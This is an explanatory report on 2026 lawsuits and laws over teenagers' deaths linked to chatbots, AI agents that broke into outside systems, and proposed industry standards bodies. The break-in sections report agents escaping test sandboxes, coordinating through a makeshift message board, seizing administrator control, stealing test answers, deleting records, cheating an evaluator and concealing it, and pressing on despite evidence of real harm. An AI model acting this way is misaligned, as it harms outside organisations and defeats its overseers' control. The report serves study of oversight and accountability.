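Four more private suits followed in San Francisco on 14 October 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes the case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father says that ChatGPT led Mathias to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that the California courts have combined many of the earlier suits into a coordinated proceeding, which the new ones should join.

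State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida was first, in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They mainly accuse the company of deceiving consumers by presenting ChatGPT as safe, so they don't have to prove that the chatbot caused a particular death. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the suits came after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety on social media.

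As of 25 October 2026, according to Moen, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

### What is known about cause

The chat logs show that troubling conversations took place, although the public has mostly seen extracts chosen by the plaintiffs' lawyers. The logs cannot show whether a child would have lived without the chatbot. Suicide usually has several causes, and people already in distress may be more likely to confide in a chatbot. A jury would not have to find that a chatbot was the only cause to hold a company liable, but no jury is known to have considered whether a chatbot was a cause.

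Research supports part of the families' account. The committee's analysis cites an experiment on chatbot sycophancy by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in March 2026. AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 percent more often than people's answers did. A single sycophantic exchange made participants more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict, and users trusted the sycophantic model more. But the experiment was about quarrels between people, so it is weak evidence about suicide. Other research the committee quotes found that many users get comfort from companion chatbots, so the chatbots could help or harm a lonely teenager.

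In October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. That would be about 1.2 million people, based on the figure of nearly 800 million weekly users in a House of Representatives memo by the Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations (2025). OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It warned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure, and it gave no separate figure for teenagers.

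These numbers don't show whether the chatbot makes people suicidal, because any service with 800 million users will have many who are. But if the safeguards failed 1 percent of those 1.2 million people, about 12,000 people a week would get a bad answer at a dangerous moment.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, cites Altman as saying that about 1,500 suicidal people may use ChatGPT each week. Altman reached this number by assuming that a tenth of the people worldwide who die by suicide each week used ChatGPT. His number is a guess about deaths, whereas OpenAI's later, much larger figure comes from analysing conversations.

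### What the companies changed

Every company in the table added or tightened protections for minors.

| Company | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | December 2024 | A separate, more restricted model for teenagers |
| | November 2025 | No open-ended chat for under-18s, announced on 29 October |
| Meta | August 2025 | Chatbots to avoid self-harm, disordered eating and romance with teenagers |
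| | October 2025 | Parental controls announced, including summaries of chats and time limits |
| | January 2026 | Teenagers' access to AI characters suspended |
| xAI | August 2025 | Kids Mode, with content filters that a parent can lock |
| OpenAI | September 2025 | Parental controls, with alerts when a teenager seems to be in acute distress |
| | January 2026 | Age prediction |
| | August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens |

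Google also strengthened its content rules for teenagers using Gemini, and Snap let parents restrict its My AI chatbot. Anthropic already required Claude's users to be at least 18.

Age prediction software estimates a user's age from how the person uses the chatbot, instead of trusting a typed birthday. According to *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026), ChatGPT automatically puts anyone it judges to be under 18 into the teenage version, and they cannot switch off its protections. Parental controls are weaker because a parent has to know about them and set them up.

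Meta's August change followed its own scandal, over internal guidance that had allowed its chatbots to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversations. FTC Commissioner Mark Meador mentions the guidance in his statement. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* describes the new rules as a response to criticism and lists sexual roleplay with minors among the conversations Meta would stop.

By early 2026 the large companies broadly agreed that teenagers should get a stricter chatbot than adults, that the chatbot should not pretend to be in love with them, and that parents should have some control. But they disagreed about how much access teenagers should have. Character.AI banned open-ended chat for minors, while OpenAI still allowed it and defended ChatGPT's memory of past chats. O'Leary argues that memory helps ChatGPT detect worrying patterns over time. The Raine complaint had alleged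 that the same feature was dangerous because it deepened Adam's attachment to the chatbot.

Garcia's suit put the danger on public record in October 2024, six months before Adam Raine died. Character.AI changed its product within weeks, but OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT only in September 2025, after Raine's parents had sued. OpenAI may have made quieter changes in between, but nothing suggests that Garcia's suit led it to act as if the same could happen with ChatGPT.

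### Lawyers, prosecutors and statutes

The companies made many of their changes in a short period, while all were under the same outside pressure. In August 2025, according to Georgetown Law, 44 state attorneys general warned Meta, Google, Apple, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others that they would answer for their decisions about children's safety. Adam's parents sued the next day. On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, sent orders to seven companies. California passed a chatbot law on 13 October. Meta announced its parental controls on 17 October, and Character.AI announced its ban on 29 October.

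Tech Justice Law helped bring both the Garcia and the Raine suits, so a company's lawyers could use one complaint to predict the next. If Judge Conway was willing to treat missing age checks as a product defect, adding them was an obvious precaution for other companies. Companies may also have copied one another. No known document shows two of them agreeing on any of these features.

In 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information for a study, without accusing them of breaking the law. The agency asked how they test companion chatbots, limit children's use of them and warn parents. Meador's statement cites the Raine complaint. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It reportedly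 sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, so this investigation extends well beyond teenagers.

In December 2025 the attorneys general wrote again, this time to 13 companies, from Anthropic and Google to small companion-app makers such as Nomi AI. The Iowa Attorney General has published the letter, which 42 attorneys general signed, according to the committee's analysis. They asked for written policies on sycophantic and delusional answers, testing before release, and procedures to recall a chatbot that the company cannot make safe. These requests resemble a draft industry standard, but prosecutors wrote them, not the companies.

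California's first chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems able to meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. The definition is broad enough to include general chatbots such as ChatGPT in some uses. The law requires companies to:

- have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, publish its details, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services;
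- tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to an AI, and remind them at least every three hours to take a break;
- take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit images away from those minors;
- report each year, from July 2027, to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

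Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have banned companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm. According to Fortune (2025), technology companies and their coalitions spent at least $2.5 million in six months lobbying against that year's AI bills in California.

### Attempts to act together

Wired reported in November 2025 that Anthropic and Stanford University had held a closed-door workshop on companion chatbots with staff from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple. Stanford Center for Youth Mental Health and Wellbeing's *Spotlight on Responsible AI for Youth Mental Health and Wellbeing* (2025) describes a separate one-day session earlier that month, where AI companies joined clinicians, researchers and young people. The session's organisers planned a vision document to guide research, policy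 and industry practice. Neither meeting is known to have led to a code that the companies adopted.

No shared benchmark for how chatbots should treat minors has appeared in 2026. OpenAI has added principles for under-18s to its Model Spec that rule out romantic engagement, encouraging emotional dependence, and claiming that ChatGPT is human. Competitors are free to copy these principles, but none is known to have adopted them. The April 2024 child-safety principles deal with sexual abuse and do not cover suicide.

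The most ambitious joint project was between OpenAI and one of its critics, the child advocacy group Common Sense Media. Each had prepared a California ballot measure on children and AI, and on 9 January 2026 Common Sense Media (2026) announced that they had merged the two into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The act would have required companies to estimate users' ages, barred chatbots from fostering emotional dependency or simulating romance with children, and banned advertising aimed at children. KQED reported in *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure* that OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill, co-sponsored by Common Sense Media, only months earlier.

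Other child-safety groups objected. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined a coalition that asked OpenAI in March to withdraw the measure. The coalition said the measure's protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue, and objected to companies writing the rules that govern them. OpenAI and Common Sense Media dropped the measure, but legislators then used its framework as the starting point for two bills.

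Competing companies cooperated more readily through trade associations. Tech Policy Press reported that TechNet, whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, thanked Newsom for vetoing AB 1064. In April 2026 a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce wrote to legislators about one of the new bills, SB 1119 (CalChamber, 2026). The coalition welcomed the bill's general approach of allowing young people to use AI with extra protections, but opposed the bill unless legislators made it less burdensome. The companies had therefore agreed through their associations on what they did not want a law to do, without agreeing on how their own chatbots should behave.

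### Adam's Law

On 10 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, officially called Adam's Law after Adam Raine. OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher (2026), *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

*SB 1119*, as reproduced by GovBuddy (2026), requires companies from July 2027 to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot. A company that lets minors use the chatbot must switch off memory of past chats and push notifications by default, though it has some room to allow memory for users aged 16 and over. It must also limit minors to one hour per session and two hours a day, unless a linked parent changes the settings. It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm or emotional reliance, simulating romantic interest, or excessively flattering a child.

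When a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must either alert a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis helpline. The final text offers this choice, although Lecher describes the parental alert as a requirement. Once the company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must tell a parent if practicable and keep the records for at least three years.

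The time limits resemble the turn limits that Microsoft set after the Sydney incident. Microsoft began to relax its limits within days, whereas under Adam's Law only a parent can relax a child's limit.

The bill changed a good deal between late June, when the committee analysed it, and September. These changes made it weaker:

- Independent audits became two-yearly instead of annual, with the first due by January 2029.
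- Companies with revenue below $500 million got an exemption from audits until 2032.
- The attorney general will receive a summary of each audit and can request the full report only for cause.
- Punitive damages disappeared.

Other changes made it stricter. The June version, for example, restricted push notifications only at certain hours, and its list of forbidden behaviour did not yet include simulating romance.

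Gizmodo, citing Politico, reported that late amendments had also narrowed the circumstances in which families could sue, and that Altman had tried to lobby Newsom. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly that week, and it is unclear whether Altman influenced the amendments.

The law also seems to leave minors in California with fewer specific protections for six months than they have now, unless another law fills the gap. It deletes the duties that SB 243 imposed for known minors, including the reminder to take breaks. That deletion should take effect in January 2027, because the text sets no other date for it, but the new duties begin six months later.

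### An industry code or the law

| Response | Same written standard? | Prompted by the deaths? | Outside check? | Consequence for a breach? | Running a year later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' own safeguards | No | Yes, in the main | No | Only through lawsuits | Mostly |
| SB 243, 2025 | Imposed by the state | Partly | No audits | Injured users can sue | In force since January 2026, partly replaced in 2027 |
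| Adam's Law, 2026 | Imposed by the state | Yes | Audits by 2029 | Civil penalties and lawsuits | Main duties start in July 2027 |

None of these is a fully joint response, because competitors did not adopt a standard together. But most parents would care more about whether the rules work than about who wrote them, and there is a good case that the law is the better route.

A code signed by the six members of the Frontier Model Forum would have left out most companion apps. Public Citizen cites a count of at least 337 that earn money, most of them from small firms that would not qualify for a group of frontier developers. The code would not have bound Character.AI, whose chatbot Sewell Setzer had been talking to, and xAI has tended to stay out of its rivals' agreements. Adam's Law applies to anyone who offers a companion chatbot in California, although its audits will not reach small firms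 for years. Analysts expected all those companion apps together to earn about $120 million in 2025, less than a quarter of the revenue at which the audits begin to apply.

A statute's other advantage is that it carries penalties. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, and families can sue for actual damages. No voluntary AI pledge so far has included anything similar. OpenAI's reply to the eight states, quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), asked for policies covering "the entire AI industry — not just one company". A company that prosecutors have singled out has a commercial reason to want its competitors bound, and a statute binds them more reliably than a code.

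Lawsuits are a limited remedy because they begin after someone has been hurt, and a settlement can end them before a court decides anything. Garcia's case raised the question of whether a chatbot's words are protected speech, which is still unresolved after two years. If a company goes bankrupt, later claimants may also have little to collect. Gaia Bernstein, a legal scholar, has proposed regulating companion bots through a public health framework, with measures ranging from bans to product recalls. Brookings (2026) presented the idea as a way to give companies an incentive to collectively design better products for young people. The framework would let a regulator act on early reports of harm without waiting for a verdict.

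An industry code could have worked faster than Adam's Law, whose first audits may come nearly five years after Sewell's death. Companies that trusted one another could have circulated a warning in the spring of 2024, when Character Technologies may already have known more than the public did. The warning could have described how a lonely teenager used the app and at what point its safeguards failed. INPO sent utilities private warnings of this kind. Adam's Law only partly serves this purpose. Each audited company must post a high-level summary of the results on its website but need not publish the full report, so its competitors may never learn the details.

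## AI agents that broke into outside systems, 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems without permission. These failures affected outsiders, whereas those of Sydney, Gemini, Grok and the companion chatbots had happened in front of the people using them. In most of the break-ins, the developers were testing how well a model could hack. To measure its full ability, they had switched off the filters that normally stop a model from carrying out attacks, and they relied on an isolated network to contain it.

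### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July, the company announced in *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) that an intruder had entered part of its production systems and that an autonomous AI agent had driven the attack from start to finish. The company did not know which model the agent used, and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

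Five days later OpenAI (2026) said that the models were its own GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it had never planned to release. Agents running on both were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software, when they got out of the test environment and onto the internet. They worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers and broke in to get them. No person directed the individual steps. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

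The published accounts give different dates because they cover different stretches of the same events. Hugging Face's own timeline, as the essayist harmoniousdiscourse summarises it in *The Courtesy Regime*, runs from 9 to 13 July and has the agents inside the company's systems for about two and a half days. OpenAI wrote in its August technical report that agents reached the internet on 8 July and compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of experts convened by the United Nations, covers May to July in its brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* because it includes what the agents had already done inside OpenAI.

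Hugging Face first counted more than 17,000 recorded events and later reported about 17,600 separate actions in its timeline. The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for the site and downloaded four private code repositories. The intrusion was deep but did little damage. The only customer data the agents accessed were five datasets connected with the test, and they ran every destructive command in a mode that only simulates the result. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models on its site.

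When Hugging Face staff asked commercial models to analyse the attack, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines. OpenAI later gave the company access to a programme for vetted defenders. A common rule on emergency access for organisations under attack would have helped, but developers are not known to have written one.

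### The warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI's technical report describes a longer series of events than its first statement, which left the impression of a sudden escape from a sealed environment. On 12 May an agent in a training run could not get a file it needed, so it left a note where other agents might find it: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own, until the notes amounted to a message board. By 26 May agents had used information from the board to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this.

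On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out the software service they were using as a message board, and the next day OpenAI found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. The company took the service offline, tightened its rules and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet a day later.

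In its 21 July statement, OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The technical report dates that discovery to 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had gone public. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. Before Bing's launch, Microsoft may have overlooked one user's complaint about Sydney on a support forum. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, had investigated an alert and found the cause.

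Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that the company should share far more details about the case so that others could learn from it, according to Forlini's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI brought in two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, which published a 91-page analysis on 26 August. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period began ten days after the decision to let the run continue. METR said that its review would answer specific questions and was not a root-cause investigation, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*.

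### Anthropic searches its own records

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's statement, Anthropic began looking for the same problem in its own tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet, and on 30 July it published the result in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations:

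- Claude Opus 4.7 was attacking a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs it attacked the real company, and it reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a booby-trapped software package to a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to go further in.
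- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

In all three incidents, Anthropic's instructions wrongly told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Irregular, the outside company that had built the environments, had left a connection open after a misunderstanding with Anthropic. The earliest incident dated from April. By 30 July Anthropic had been in touch with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

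Anthropic argued that its case was different from OpenAI's and closer to an operational failure than a model failure, but it changed its mind within six weeks. In its follow-up, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then widened the search to 481 million records. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no further case as severe. Anthropic also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked, which it had not mentioned in its July post.

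Experiments on Mythos 5 prompted the change of mind. Researchers restarted the model from points in the original run and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often, but it behaved much the same until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated copy of the scenario, it took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. When the researchers restarted the research model that had stopped by itself, it usually carried on, so it may have stopped in July by chance.

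Anthropic now describes two faults in the models: they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they were willing to cause harm to finish a task. It also regretted using what Claude had written to make strong claims about what Claude believed.

### A statistics portal in Australia

On 24 September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June. The site publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to the government, the agent reached both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). OpenAI says the model saw aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. Albanese says it also wrote files to an internal server, a claim investigators were still examining. Both say there is no evidence that anyone's personal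 records were exposed. OpenAI told Australia 84 days after the event, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). Emails and texts published in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that officials in Canberra were slow too.

The Australian case may be the most revealing of the smaller incidents, although it did the least harm, because the model was doing an ordinary task, researching the cost of public healthcare. Anthropic had written that such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack anything. That statement was about Claude, and the Australian case makes it harder to extend to other companies' agents.

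More cases came out over the same weeks. On 7 September Collins (2026) reported another incident that OpenAI had been slow to disclose, in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*. OpenAI began keeping a public page of incidents, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, where it still ranks the Hugging Face incident as the most severe. The British government's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access. Anthropic acknowledged the case in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

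| Incident | When | Who found it | When the organisation learned whose agent it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July |
| Anthropic's first three | From April | Anthropic, on 24 July | From 27 July |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | Anthropic, in August | By early September |
| Australian portal | June | Unclear | 84 days later |

Hugging Face is the only organisation in the table known to have caught the intruder itself, and it employs people who specialise in AI.

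### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research prototype and tightened controls on its infrastructure, accepting that this would slow its research. In August it published a plan to harden its networks, monitor what its models write as they reason, train them better and centralise its response to incidents.

The plan covers training as well as security, because OpenAI traced part of the problem to tasks that its agents could not finish. In a training run on 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, completing a spreadsheet using files it could not reach. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried to break into the service that supplied its software. OpenAI concluded that persistence, which makes an agent useful, can also make its misbehaviour worse. It planned work on reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding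 at tasks, and on auditing whether a model does what its developers intend.

OpenAI also concluded that the guardrails in its commercial products would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. It had deliberately left them off during the test, so a model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol was running without them.

The analysis by METR and Redwood provides little evidence on whether the new safeguards work. It focused on how the agents had cooperated through the message board, according to Fortune, and OpenAI published its plan the same day.

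### Who had to report

Hardly any of this disclosure was compulsory. The strongest American law on the subject is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The statute's definition covers four situations:

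1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and a death or injury results.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.

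A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. None of the 2026 intrusions killed or injured anyone, and the damage was a tiny fraction of $1 billion, so the first three categories do not apply.

The fourth is less clear. harmoniousdiscourse argues that it does not fit the Hugging Face case because OpenAI had switched off the relevant controls, but this is only partly right. OpenAI had switched off the filters against hacking, but the network isolation was still in force and the agents got past it. The exception for evaluations doesn't obviously apply either, because ExploitGym measures hacking, not deceit. It is harder to say whether getting round a network control is "deceptive", and whether stealing test answers shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The UN panel found that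 agents had cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, which a prosecutor could cite. OpenAI may have had a duty to report, but a careful lawyer could have advised that it had none. Anthropic's position was easier because it found no sign that Claude had tried to conceal anything.

The public would have learned little from a report to the state, because the law exempts such reports from public-records requests. Ordinary data-breach laws may also have applied to the company whose user data Opus 4.7 downloaded. But those laws generally require the organisation that holds the data to notify people, which it can't do until it notices the breach.

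A bill in Congress had the same gap. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger. But as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains, the bill would require reports only of events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach happened during structured testing. The sponsors had drafted the text on 13 July, before anyone outside the two companies knew of the breach.

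### Warning shot or advertisement

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" to the world, as Muncaster (2026) reported in Infosecurity Magazine. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers and ranks loss of control over AI as the world's most pressing problem, agreed in *'Warning shots' for AI*. It wrote that events were now confirming arguments that had once been theoretical.

In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the 40-member UN panel wrote that the immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was.

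Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject the second half of that. They argue that the agents did what their makers had built them to do, because a system with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and no enforced rules will take a harmful shortcut. They think companies create hype by presenting failures of testing as startling feats by a machine, and that competitors add to it with stories about their own supposedly powerful models. They propose holding the companies liable.

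The charge of advertising fits OpenAI's first statement fairly well. The statement emphasized "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and ended by inviting defenders to apply for access to the models. The timing of later disclosures also fits, since the spectacular case came out in days and the less dramatic German and Australian ones took weeks or months, though slow internal reviews could also explain the delay. The charge fits Anthropic poorly. Claude got in through a connection that a contractor had left open, using basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords, which is little to boast about. A company seeking publicity would also have had no reason to publish a second account that made its models look worse than the first had.

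Engineering failures explain how the agents got out. Anthropic accepts that none of its incidents would have happened on a properly isolated network, and OpenAI's staff could see the problem on 27 June. Saxe, an expert whom Scientific American interviewed, thought better planning could have limited the breach, although he did not know the details of OpenAI's setup. He still expected people to look back on the breach as an inflection point.

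Engineering does not explain why the agents behaved as they did once they were out. A sealed network would have kept Mythos 5 away from real companies, but it would not have changed the model's tendency to carry on when the evidence shows it should stop. Newer versions do this less, but the 30 percent rate in a simulation is still high. The warning is right to the extent that current agents will sometimes break into a stranger's systems to finish a task, and their developers can take months to notice. There is much less evidence that agents have lasting aims of their own. OpenAI's agents cooperated on a large scale, but they did so to get the answers to a test, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of its cases.

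### Rivals with the same fault

OpenAI took almost a year after Megan Garcia sued Character.AI to add parental controls to ChatGPT, while Anthropic began checking its own test runs two days after OpenAI's statement about Hugging Face. Anthropic was probably faster partly because a computer could easily check whether any test run had reached the internet when it should not have. Nobody could search chat records nearly as precisely for a child who was about to be harmed. The agents' victims were also organisations with logs, lawyers and in some cases security teams, so they might trace an intrusion to its source and call the police. An agent that gets loose can also reach a competitor as easily as anyone else, so each developer has a direct interest in how well the others contain their agents.

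As of early August, harmoniousdiscourse found no comparable disclosure from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral or the main Chinese companies. Because they had no duty to report, their silence could mean that they had no incidents, had not looked for any, or chose not to disclose them. Both companies that did disclose incidents got bad press for it, which gives others less reason to come forward.

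Even OpenAI and Anthropic responded separately. Each searched its own records by its own criteria and negotiated its own terms with METR. OpenAI's terms for the incident review covered one week of events. Anthropic agreed to an initial eight weeks, with access to records from outside the period of the incidents and to staff who may share confidential information. METR has now taken on reviews of both competitors, making it the nearest thing the industry has to INPO's inspectors, but it has no common standard to hold them to, cannot penalize them, and cannot return without an invitation.

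A shared standard for test environments would be an obvious place to begin, because developers use the same firms to build them. One outside company built the environments in all four of Anthropic's incidents. The Next Web, in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*, called this a supply-chain problem and cited its earlier report that three breaches at three laboratories involved the same vendor. Anthropic has since set requirements that its partners must meet before they run unreleased models without safeguards, but these bind only its own partners. Whether developers would accept common rules became a live question in September, with the reported plans for SAFA and then the White House accord.

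## The planned standards authority and the White House accord, 2026

The idea of an industry body to write rules for frontier AI slightly predates the news of the break-ins. This order matters for the comparison with nuclear power, because people cannot plan a body in response to an accident they have not heard about. Some of the key dates are only two days apart.

### Washington acts first

President Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May at a ceremony with technology executives. The White House pulled it at the last minute, after he and his advisers had doubts and some executives objected. The version issued on 1 June set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government powerful models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule*. The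 Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary* reports that an earlier proposal would have made a 90-day review mandatory.

In June the government also used a much blunter tool, an export-control order, to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, overnight. Officials feared what hackers could do with them. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure to follow. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. OpenAI released the model to the public in early July, after tests with the Commerce Department. The same week, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol got onto the internet from OpenAI's test environment.

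Meanwhile, the companies were proposing more predictable arrangements. OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the blueprint would write recent state laws, including California's SB 53, into federal law. Google's proposal followed on 25 June, in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026).

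Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) called for a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. The industry would pay for it, a federal department such as Commerce or Energy would supervise it, and its board would mix independent directors with company representatives. Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. Google suggested defining a frontier model at first by a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training, and later by a test of whether the model could give real help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

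Google's audits would start with a limited annual check, in which an outside firm would assess whether a company had followed its own published safety framework. The auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, the company could fix problems before the report was final, and the report would go to FARO in confidence. INPO's inspectors, by comparison, spent two weeks of each inspection at the plant. An auditor working from documents such as model cards would probably not have learned that OpenAI's staff let a suspicious test run continue on 27 June.

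On 14 July Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his own version as a personal essay. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a standards body that would set rules and test models. Developers would submit their most advanced models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and signs of deception. The body would eventually write its own questions and keep them secret so that developers could not train their models to pass. If the situation became serious enough, it could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

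Hassabis's two best-known rivals wanted government to have a larger role. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* compares the three plans. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block models from its first day. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted an American-led international forum, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies.

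### What the dates show

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Washington freezes Anthropic's models; OpenAI restricts the launch of GPT-5.6 |
| 25 June | Google proposes FARO |
| 9–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 14 July | Hassabis publishes his proposal |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI says the agents were its own |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slower pace and coordinated testing |
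| 15 September | OpenAI confirms that it is working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body |
| 24 September | The Information reports the plan for SAFA |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord |
| 3 December | The White House publishes deadlines for the accord |

Hassabis published two days before anyone outside Hugging Face had heard of the break-in there, and five days before OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible, so he can't have been reacting to it. He told Axios that he had spent months briefing the Trump administration, the heads of other laboratories and European officials. He called Washington's treatment of Mythos and Fable "a bit of a wake-up call".

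That gives the companies a fairly ordinary motive, because a firm that can lose its main product overnight has a strong interest in rules it can plan around, whatever it thinks about safety. Hassabis also called the hacking abilities of current models "warning shots", so danger was part of his case, but he meant the danger of what models could do, as in the Frontier Model Forum's earlier work.

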